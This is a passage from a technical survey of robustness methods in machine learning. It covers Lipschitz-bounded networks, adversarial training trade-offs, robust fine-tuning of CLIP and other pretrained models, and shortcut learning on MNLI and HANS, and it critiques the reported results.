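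They give a further reason to prefer a cap to a penalty. Standard learning theory guarantees that a weighted sum of losses will be similar on new data, but not that each loss in the sum will be. Their theorem covers the objective and the constraint separately, and it requires about the same order of examples as ordinary training. Robustness may still be hard to learn from a limited sample. Robey and colleagues have to assume that the worst-case loss on the training images is close to the worst-case loss on new images, and they call the general question an open area of research.

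These accuracies are out of date. *VanillaBench* found that the gap is smaller for newer robust models, and Raghunathan and colleagues had already closed part of it with extra unlabelled images.

### Limiting how far the output can move

Adversarial training protects only against attacks resembling those in its search. A limit on the Lipschitz constant holds for every small change. Let $m$ be the lead of the predicted label's score over the score of another label, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of that lead. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $K\varepsilon$, so it can't put the other label ahead if

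$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{K}.$$

With a lead of 3 and a constant $K$ of 15, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. However, a small $K$ alone gives little protection. Dividing all scores by 15 reduces $K$ to 1 but also reduces the lead to 0.2, so the protected distance stays the same.

The simplest way to bound $K$ for a whole network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. Three layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 8. The true constant may be far smaller, because successive layers may not stretch the same direction most.

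Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared several ways of keeping the matrices within a limit after each training step. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks the singular values that were already within the limit. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the singular values near the limit. It applies simple polynomials such as $x-\alpha x^3$ to the matrix, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shrinkage, and so avoids computing the singular values one by one.

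How tightly weight decay limits a weight matrix also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Each step of the Muon optimiser has a known maximum size $\eta$. If weight decay shrinks the matrix by a fraction $\eta d$ at every step, its largest singular value $\sigma$ stops growing when $\sigma = (1-\eta d)\sigma+\eta$, or $\sigma = 1/d$. A decay rate $d$ of 0.1 therefore limits $\sigma$ to 10. AdamW, a more common optimiser, has no such limit on its steps.

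A transformer needs other changes as well, because its standard attention operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention scores and removed the normalisation layers. They also replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, because the sum can double distances at every layer even if the block itself never increases them.

### Why a tight limit reduces fit

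A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give very different scores to two inputs that lie close together, even if their labels differ. Suppose the inputs are 0.2 apart and the lead of one label over the other has a constant of 1. The lead can then change by at most 0.2 between them, so at best it is $+0.1$ for one input and $-0.1$ for the other. The network classifies both correctly but gives each correct label a probability of only 52.5%. The loss is 0.644, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing. With a constant of 50, the leads could be $+5$ and $-5$ and the loss 0.007. Since training minimises loss, a tightly limited network may misclassify some of these close inputs to gain larger leads on inputs that are easier to separate.

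Predicting text makes this problem worse, because changing one word can change what should come next. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text and measured how often they predicted the next token:

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
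| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10 reduces accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound so large that it guarantees almost nothing, since even a lead of one million would protect only against perturbations smaller than $10^{-258}$. The bound is probably very loose, because the largest internal value in this model on a large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The limits on the weights did keep training stable, since the same altered design diverged without them.

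On a small task, a Lipschitz bound did little harm to performance. A transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published model, though Newhouse and colleagues note that the published model may not have been carefully tuned.

The only networks tested against attacks were small fully connected ones for CIFAR-10. Two of them had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, but bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger, and it was less confident on clean images. The two networks differed in optimiser as well as weight limit, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also shows robustness without a loss of clean accuracy only at an accuracy that modern image classifiers easily exceed.

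### Penalties that only encourage a small constant

Khan and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that penalises stretching without ruling it out. Their network turns each image $x$ into a short list of numbers $\phi(x)$. During training they add random noise to get a neighbour $x'$, and they charge the network whenever

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| > K\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A prototype classifier then gives each image the label of the nearest prototype, an example image that stands for one class. This combination is appealing because it gives a guarantee for the image itself. If no change shorter than $q$ in $\phi(x)$ can alter the label, and the network stretches distances by at most $K$, then no change to the image shorter than $q/K$ can alter the label.

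Khan and colleagues set $K = 0.032$ and compared three classifiers on top of the same networks. The changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points, depended mostly on the dataset:

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette (10 kinds of photograph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.1 | −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Support vector machine | +0.1 | −2.0 | −9.8 |
| Prototype | +0.3 | −2.7 | −9.2 |

Part of the accuracy loss on Imagenette comes from slower training, since the penalised networks had not caught up when training stopped after 50 passes. A heavier penalty reduced accuracy much more. With a weight of 100 instead of 1, the network lost 46 points of clean accuracy on Imagenette and 11 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 on MNIST.

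The penalty clearly improved accuracy under attack on MNIST. The penalised prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.2, while all three unpenalised classifiers fell to nearly zero. The evidence on colour photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed the same average change, 0.194, to fool the prototype classifier with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues report in their results that the penalty helped the other two classifiers on photographs under small attacks, but in their discussion they limit the gains to MNIST.

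They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't certify anything. At the chosen weight, 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded the limit, with an average stretch of 0.081. The worst stretch could be far larger, for the geometric reason given in the first section. A network that responds to only one of the 3,072 input directions stretches a change in that direction about 55 times as much as a change in a typical random direction.

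Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compared a penalty with a strict limit for text. They measured distance as the number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Their classifiers, small convolutional networks, judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Verified accuracy is the share of sentences for which the Lipschitz bound proves that the answer is right and that no single edit can change it:

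| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Penalty, weight 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Limit of 1 | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

A classifier that gave every sentence the same label would score 55.7%. The penalties therefore left either almost no verified accuracy or a classifier close to that constant one. No perturbation can change a constant answer, so the 34.1% in the fourth row, the table's best figure for protection, is weak evidence of useful robustness. When distances inside the network were measured differently, the heaviest penalty gave a verified accuracy of 55.7%, exactly the constant classifier's score.

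The strict limit avoided both outcomes, though it lowered clean accuracy by over 20 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limit works better and removes the need to search for a penalty weight. But they tried only three weights, each ten times the last, and the bound fell from 8.8 to 0.1 between the two largest. A weight between those two might have worked as well as the limit.

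The proofs also underestimate robustness. On news articles, one of the paper's classifiers had 74.8% clean accuracy, and the Lipschitz bound verified 38.8% accuracy under one edit. Testing every possible edit showed that the true figure was 62.1%, so almost two thirds of the gap between clean and verified accuracy came from the looseness of the bound. But the exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while the Lipschitz bound took about a hundredth of a second. The Lipschitz method doesn't yet cover transformers, because their tokenisers and attention both violate its assumptions.

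### Robust to attacks, less robust to new settings

Protection against attacks may also reduce accuracy on inputs from a new setting. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) starts from a linear model with weights $\theta$. Some of its features determine the answer, while others, such as the background of a photograph, are only correlated with it in the training data. An attacker who may move the input a distance $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, so adversarial training favours small weights.

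Suppose a background feature $s$ always equals the real feature $x$ in training, and the correct answer is $x$. If a model puts weight 1 on $x$ and 0 on $s$, the attacker can shift its prediction by $\varepsilon$. A model with weight ½ on each feature makes the same predictions on clean data, but the attacker can shift them by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}$, or about $0.71\varepsilon$. Adversarial training therefore puts weight on $s$. If $s$ later becomes independent of $x$, and both have variance 1, the second model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, while the first model's stays at 0.

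The effect depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. If the attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, as in the usual attacks on images, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both models, so using the background brings no benefit. Using the background does help if its feature has larger values than the real one. If its values are three times as large, a weight of a third on the background alone gives the same predictions and cuts the largest possible shift to a third.

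Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with a limit on the perturbation's total distance and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy dropped when an object's background came from an image of a random class instead of another image of the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks with a total-distance limit, but in only five of the ten with a per-pixel limit. In the most affected network, the drop was 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design. In a test with birds placed on land or water backgrounds, the accuracy gap was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten networks with a total-distance limit and six of the ten with a per-pixel limit.

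This agrees with the linear model and suggests that the harm is reliable only for protection against attacks of limited total distance. For the per-pixel attacks in the earlier tables, the harm appeared in five or six networks out of ten, which is close to what chance would produce.

The networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints, where their accuracy fell by a larger share than on ImageNet. Their accuracy on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, which leave the background in place, fell by roughly the same share as their ImageNet accuracy. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence, because any less accurate network might lose a larger share of its accuracy there. The right comparison would be with ordinary networks whose ImageNet accuracy is equally low.

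In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the label, and they kept the tint in the test images. When the tint predicted the label more strongly in training, ordinary networks were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images. The tint was an easy cue that the attacks did not readily erase, but it would not have helped on images without it.

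## Does staying close to the pretrained model preserve robustness?

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that already work well on a broad range of inputs. The developer can therefore require the new weights or outputs to stay close to the old ones, which isn't possible when training from scratch. Descent constraints don't require this, even in the fine-tuning of Llama described earlier, because they restrict only how the loss falls from layer to layer.

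Most of the experiments use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a unit-length vector called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding towards the embedding of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

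Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much better at ImageNet and worse at some other images of the same classes. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, report these accuracies for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that cuts images into squares of 16 pixels:

| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected in a similar way) | 61.9% | 70.6% |
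| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 77.7% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 49.9% | 36.1% |

The average over the four shifted sets falls from 59.4% to 54.1%, even though accuracy on the mildest shift rises by almost 9 points. Accuracy can fall much further on other classes. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned the same architecture on ImageNet and tested it on ten other tasks. Its average accuracy on those tasks fell from 66.0% to 35.7%, and its accuracy on kinds of flower fell from 71% to 16%. Ordinary fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, so the embedding of a flower image may no longer lie near the embedding of the text that names it.

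### Why more ID accuracy can mean less OOD accuracy

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the correct answer for an image is its shape $s$, which has variance 1, and the model predicts $as + bt$, where $t$ is the texture. In photographs, texture is always three times the shape. In sketches, texture has the same variance but is unrelated to shape. The pretrained weights are $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, so the mean squared error is 0.25 on both kinds of image.

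Fine-tuning on photographs by gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so $b$ rises three times as fast as $a$. Training stops at $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.15$, where the error on photographs is zero. On sketches, the error is now $(1-0.55)^2 + 9\times 0.15^2 = 0.405$. The table shows the errors when only part of this change is kept:

| Share of the change | Error on photographs | Error on sketches |
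|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.203 | 0.247 |
| 25% | 0.141 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.276 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.405 |

The first part of the change from the pretrained model improves accuracy on both photographs and sketches, because the pretrained model relied too little on shape. Further change makes the model rely on texture, which improves accuracy on photographs but reduces it on sketches. A quarter of the change removes almost half of the error on photographs and leaves the error on sketches the same as the pretrained model's.

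### Penalty, projection and averaging

Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed a regulariser in 2018, called L2-SP, that penalises the squared distance from them:

$$\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

A constraint would instead keep the weights within a ball of radius $r$ around $\theta_0$. After each training step, the algorithm checks the distance and, if the weights have left the ball, pulls them straight back to its surface:

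$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0+\min\Big(1,\frac{r}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}\Big)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

If the weights have moved a distance of 5 from their pretrained values and the radius is 2, the algorithm multiplies the change by 0.4. TPGM, a 2023 method, learns a separate radius for each layer from validation data. FTP, a faster successor, learns the radii from training data.

The remaining restraint leaves training alone. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes normally to get weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and then averages them with the old ones:

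$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}} .$$

In the two-weight model these methods are interchangeable. A penalty with $\lambda = 20$, a ball of radius 0.079 and an average with $\alpha = 0.5$ all give the 50% row of the table. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging the weights can fail badly. In a tiny network that computes $w_1w_2x$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give the output $x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, always gives zero. WiSE-FT works because accuracy happens to stay high along the straight line from CLIP's pretrained weights to its fine-tuned ones. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 is usually close to the best for ordinary fine-tuning, but not for its own method, whose weights may have left the region where accuracy stays high along this line.

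Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, reran the two later methods on ImageNet. Here OOD accuracy is the average over ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R, and ViT-B/32 is a coarser version of CLIP with squares of 32 pixels:

| Method | ViT-B/32: ID, OOD | ViT-B/16: ID, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.4, 55.6 | 68.4, 62.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9, 56.0 | 81.3, 60.4 |
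| Projection (TPGM) | 74.1, 56.9 | 82.9, 65.5 |
| Averaging (WiSE-FT) | 70.2, 56.1 | 82.5, 66.6 |

On ViT-B/16, both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. On ViT-B/32, averaging lowers ID accuracy by 4.7 points and raises OOD accuracy by 0.1, which is almost never worthwhile. L2-SP shows the opposite pattern. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, it raised ID accuracy by 1.5 points and OOD accuracy by 2.1 on ViT-B/32, but on ViT-B/16 it lowered ID accuracy by 5.8 points and raised OOD accuracy by 8.3. By the break-even formula, the ViT-B/16 result is a net gain once more than 41% of images are shifted. Such differences may arise only because the same $\lambda$ restrains one network more tightly than the other.

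### When the pretrained model is poor

Staying close to the pretrained model can preserve only what that model already does well. CLIP is bad at classifying land use in satellite images, with 23.5% OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16 on the FMoW dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy to 61.2%, while L2-SP raised it only to 57.3%. L2-SP's ID accuracy was also 5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's.

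Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, found the same for averaging. They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on nine shifted sets of questions. Six of these sets modify the training dataset in some way (near OOD), and three come from entirely different sources (far OOD):

| Method | ID | Near OOD | Far OOD |
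|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| Averaging (WiSE-FT) | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| Projection (FTP) | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 |
| Directional projection (DiGraP) | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning didn't reduce robustness here, so there was no lost robustness to restore, and averaging with a weak model lowered every score. FTP's result is harder to explain, and Huang and colleagues don't settle it. FTP lost 4.5 points of ID accuracy but gained 4.2 on the questions furthest from the training data, where the pretrained model did worst. Perhaps the constraint helped there by limiting how closely the model could fit its training questions, regardless of how useful the pretrained weights were.

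DiGraP, their own method, restrains the direction of each step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss and $d = \theta - \theta_0$ the change so far. A training step moves the weights along $-g$, which leads further from the pretrained weights when $g\cdot d$ is negative. In that case, DiGraP removes a share $\omega$ of the outward part:

$$g \leftarrow g-\omega\,\frac{g\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d .$$

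If $d = (2,0)$ and $g = (-3,1)$, an ordinary step goes in the direction $(3,-1)$. With $\omega = 0.5$ the direction is $(1.5,-1)$, and with $\omega = 1$ it is $(0,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $d$. This method amounts to L2-SP with a $\lambda$ that differs between layers and changes at every step. Training also adjusts $\omega$, which starts at zero and rises when removing more of the last outward step would have lowered the loss on the current batch.

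On DomainNet, where a network learns from photographs and then has to classify drawings, paintings and other pictures, DiGraP gave a CLIP model 86.2% ID and 51.3% OOD accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 86.5% and 49.8%, and L2-SP gave almost the same. For a ResNet with different pretraining, DiGraP improved ID accuracy by 0.2 points and OOD accuracy by 3.5. Huang and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to its one setting, the learning rate of $\omega$, which is true of ID accuracy. But when they posed DomainNet as questions to PaliGemma, OOD accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 61.2% across the settings they tried, a gain of 0.4 to 1.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

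### Distance between weights and distance between functions

All these methods measure how far the weights have moved, but robustness depends on how far the outputs have moved. The two can differ greatly, even in the tiny network $w_1w_2x$. Moving $(w_1,w_2)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, a distance of 2.8, leaves every output unchanged, while moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1.5,1.5)$, a distance of only 0.7, more than doubles every output.

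Chopra and colleagues divided the length of the weight change by the length of the pretrained weights and compared the result with accuracy on eight tasks that the networks had not been fine-tuned for. Networks whose weights had moved further generally did worse, with a correlation of −0.82. But an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/32 moved by 0.38 and lost 2.1 points of accuracy, while one fine-tuned with PMG-AFT to resist adversarial attacks moved by only 0.13 and lost 14.1 points. In this comparison, what the network learned mattered more than how far its weights moved.

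Which layers change may also matter. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) copied layers one after another from CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet into the original model. As the middle and deep layers were copied, accuracy on images of food, flowers and cars fell, both with and without attacks. The paper concludes that these layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet's objects and recommends changing only the early ones.

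Yuan and colleagues argue that distance in weights, embeddings or class scores is an imperfect proxy, and that a regulariser should act on the function itself. Their method adds two terms to the loss:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(\tilde x)-f_0(\tilde x)\|^2+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the pretrained model and $\tilde x$ is a randomly distorted copy of a training image $x$, which stands in for OOD data. The first term, alignment, keeps the new model's outputs on distorted images close to those of the pretrained model. The second, consistency, makes the new model give similar outputs for an image and its distorted copy. KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

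The results on ImageNet are among the best of any method here:

| Network | Pretrained: ID, OOD | Ordinary fine-tuning: ID, OOD | Both terms: ID, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.3, 49.8 | 76.2, 45.4 | 79.0, 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3, 59.4 | 81.3, 54.1 | 83.3, 63.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.8, 43.6 | 76.2, 41.6 | 76.9, 46.3 |

It is less clear whether closeness to the pretrained function produced the OOD gains. For ViT-B/32, Yuan and colleagues write that the alignment term restores OOD accuracy to its pretrained level and that the consistency term alone gives 48.5%, but their detailed results list 48.5% for alignment and 51.7% for consistency. If the detailed results are right, most of the gain comes from the consistency term, which doesn't involve the pretrained model. The paper also doesn't report results for ordinary fine-tuning on the distorted images, so part of the gain may come from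 the distortions themselves.

Their direct test of the proxy argument is weak too. They moved CLIP by the same numerical distance in weights, embeddings, class scores and function space, and found that the moves in function space harmed accuracy least. But a distance of 0.5 is a different amount of change in each space, and a small change in a model's outputs leaves most of its predictions unchanged almost by definition.

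On wildlife camera photographs, the method raised ViT-B/16's OOD F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 22.3 to 39.3. Suzuki and colleagues reached 35.0 on this dataset with ordinary fine-tuning of the same architecture. A poorly tuned baseline may therefore explain much of the method's gain, although the comparison is rough because they started from different pretrained weights.

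### Keeping the embeddings in the same arrangement

Suzuki and colleagues preserve something else, the positions of embeddings relative to each other. These matter because CLIP classifies an image by finding the nearest text. If fine-tuning moves every embedding by the same vector, all the distances between them stay the same. Their method, difference vector equalization (DiVE), therefore takes a separate set of three million captioned images and computes how far each embedding has moved,

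$$u(x)=f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x),$$

and likewise $v(t)$ for each caption $t$. One penalty pulls all these difference vectors towards their running average. Another pulls the vector of each image towards that of its own caption. Images from the new task are free to move differently, which is how the model can still learn.

DiVE also keeps CLIP's original training loss, which rewards matching images with text, instead of adding a new classification layer. An earlier method, FLYP, consists of this step alone. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that the same step improves robustness across datasets and domain shifts when fine-tuning against attacks. The table gives ViT-B/16 results on ImageNet, with five shifted sets for OOD and ten other tasks for zero-shot accuracy:

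| Method | ID | OOD | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| FLYP with averaged weights | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE with averaged weights | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

More than half of DiVE's OOD gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from FLYP. Averaging adds 2.8 of the remaining 3.7 points without further training. DiVE's main advantage is on unrelated tasks, where it leads FLYP with averaging by 6.4 points. Its results vary little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.1 points. DiVE takes 64% longer to train than FLYP and uses almost three times the memory. With a smaller reference set of 118,000 captioned images, it still reached 62.3% OOD accuracy and 62.2% zero-shot accuracy.

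Suzuki and colleagues' explanation for DiVE's success is open to doubt. They compare DiVE with SnD, which pulls every difference vector on the reference images towards zero and reached only 60.7% OOD accuracy. They conclude that a target of zero is too strict and that DiVE's common shift leaves more flexibility. Yet they also report that DiVE's difference vectors have an average length of 0.001 or less, on embeddings of length 1, so DiVE also comes very close to zero movement. The correlation between pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning was 0.98 for DiVE and 0.85 for SnD, so DiVE preserved the original arrangement better. SnD was the looser restraint as they ran it, with a penalty weight of 1 against DiVE's 1,000 and no restraint on captions. They mention that a heavier SnD penalty raises zero-shot accuracy but severely lowers ID accuracy. That would support their explanation,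 but they give no figures for it.

### Adding protection against attacks

None of the methods so far protects against adversarial perturbations. In the tests of Chopra and colleagues, an attack that changes each pixel by up to 4/255 (about 0.016) reduces the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, WiSE-FT and TPGM to zero. Their method, GRACE, aims at ID, OOD and adversarial accuracy together, and combines three parts:

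- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 64, this means 98,304 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. It limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not the distance.
- Weight perturbation looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on attacked images, and trains the network to do well despite it. Layers where the loss curves more sharply get more complex perturbations.
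- Gram-volume alignment takes an image's embedding in its clean form, under attack and with perturbed weights, and penalises the volume of the box that the three vectors span.

The last part is a weaker constraint than it appears, because the volume is zero whenever the three embeddings lie in one plane, even if they differ. If the clean and weight-perturbed embeddings are identical, the attacked embedding can point in any direction without increasing the penalty.

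The paper's summary states that GRACE improves ID accuracy by 10.8% and adversarial accuracy by 13.5% while keeping OOD accuracy at 57.0%, against 57.4% for the pretrained model. These gains have different baselines. The first is relative to CLIP before any fine-tuning, while the second matches the paper's figure for ordinary fine-tuning. The adversarial score is also an average of four numbers, one of which is accuracy on unaltered photographs that happen to be difficult. (For ordinary fine-tuning, the four numbers average 6.45 and not the 8.95 printed, so this gain should be 16 points.) The OOD score mixes shifted ImageNet images with unrelated tasks. Separating these measures gives a plainer comparison for ViT-B/32:

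| Method | ID | Shifted ImageNet | ID under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.4 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 0 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 41.6 | 26.8 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 25.4 |

GRACE thus lowers ID accuracy by 0.7 points and OOD accuracy by 1.6 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raises accuracy under attack by 25 points. On ImageNet itself, it has higher overall accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning once more than 2.5% of images are attacked, against 38% for PMG-AFT. GRACE loses far less accuracy for each point of robustness gained than adversarial training from scratch did on CIFAR-10. However, the attack was about half the size used there, and the test used only one of the attacks in a standard set, so true robustness may be lower. Other recent work still shows a trade-off between familiar and shifted images. *AGFT* (2026), another method for fine-tuning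 against attacks, had the best clean and attacked accuracy on ImageNet-R and Sketch, but a competing method did better on ImageNet.

GRACE also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attack. Raising the attack size in training from 1/255 to 4/255 raised ID accuracy under attack from 18.7% to 25.4%, but lowered ID accuracy from 75.1% to 74.2% and OOD accuracy from 55.2% to 54.4%.

### A trade-off or a gain on both sides?

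The table compares the methods on ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, in percentage points. Each row uses the baselines from the same paper, and the papers average over different shifted sets, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Method | ID, against ordinary fine-tuning | OOD, against ordinary fine-tuning | OOD, against pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | −5.8 | +8.3 | +2.9 |
| TPGM | +1.6 | +5.1 | +2.9 |
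| WiSE-FT | +1.2 | +6.2 | +4.0 |
| Function-space terms | +2.0 | +8.9 | +3.6 |
| DiVE | +1.2 | +8.3 | +4.5 |
| GRACE | +1.0 | +2.7 | +0.5 |

Five of the six improve both ID and OOD accuracy, and all six end up more robust than the model they started from. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently moves this network too far from the pretrained model, even for ID accuracy. With limited data, a constraint can also reduce estimation error, which the two-weight model can't show because it has unlimited data. The pattern is less reliable elsewhere. On ViT-B/32, TPGM, WiSE-FT and GRACE all lower ID accuracy, and GRACE lowers OOD accuracy too. The GRACE figures for ViT-B/16 also need some caution, because in the same set of results ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises accuracy on car models from 60% to 68%, whereas Suzuki and colleagues saw it fall from 65% to 11%.

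These gains don't appear to come from tuning on the shifted test sets. Huang and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues, and Chopra and colleagues all chose their settings on ID validation data. Suzuki and colleagues used the same ImageNet images to choose the penalty weight and to report ID accuracy, which could slightly inflate their ID accuracy but not their OOD accuracy. Yuan and colleagues don't say how they chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. There is still a milder form of selection, because researchers develop and compare all these methods on the same few variants of ImageNet.

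Choosing settings on ID data alone works only when the restraint also improves ID accuracy. For FLYP on ViT-B/16, the $\alpha$ with the best ID accuracy also raised OOD accuracy by 2.8 points. On ViT-B/32, averaging with the ordinarily fine-tuned weights lowered ID accuracy by 4.7 points at the $\alpha$ that Chopra and colleagues used. A developer who used only ID data to compare that $\alpha$ with no averaging would choose no averaging, regardless of how many shifted images the model would have to classify in use.

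## What does it cost to stop a language model using shortcuts?

A language model can fail even on clean text if it has learned a shortcut that predicts the right answer only in its training data. The best-studied case is natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from the earlier MNLI experiments. The first sentence in each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. In MNLI, a hypothesis that only repeats words from the premise usually follows from it, so a model can do well on such pairs by answering "implied" whenever the words match, without working out who did what to whom.

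### Shared words in MNLI and HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS to catch models that assume a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. They used sentence templates to generate 30,000 pairs of premises and hypotheses. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

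They then trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models at the time. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT never gave the right answer when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

MNLI has few training examples that would push a model to learn a better rule than word overlap. Among the training pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 and doesn't follow in 261. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with another shortcut.

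### Why ignoring a shortcut lowers ID accuracy

The MNLI test set comes from the same source as the training set, so the shortcut works there too, and a model that ignores it gives up useful evidence. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how much the evidence is worth. They consider a yes-or-no label and assume that, once the label is known, the shortcut $s$ is independent of the relevant content. If $q$ is the probability of "yes" given the content alone, the best prediction $p$ on the training distribution satisfies

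$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{yes})}{P(s\mid\text{no})}.$$

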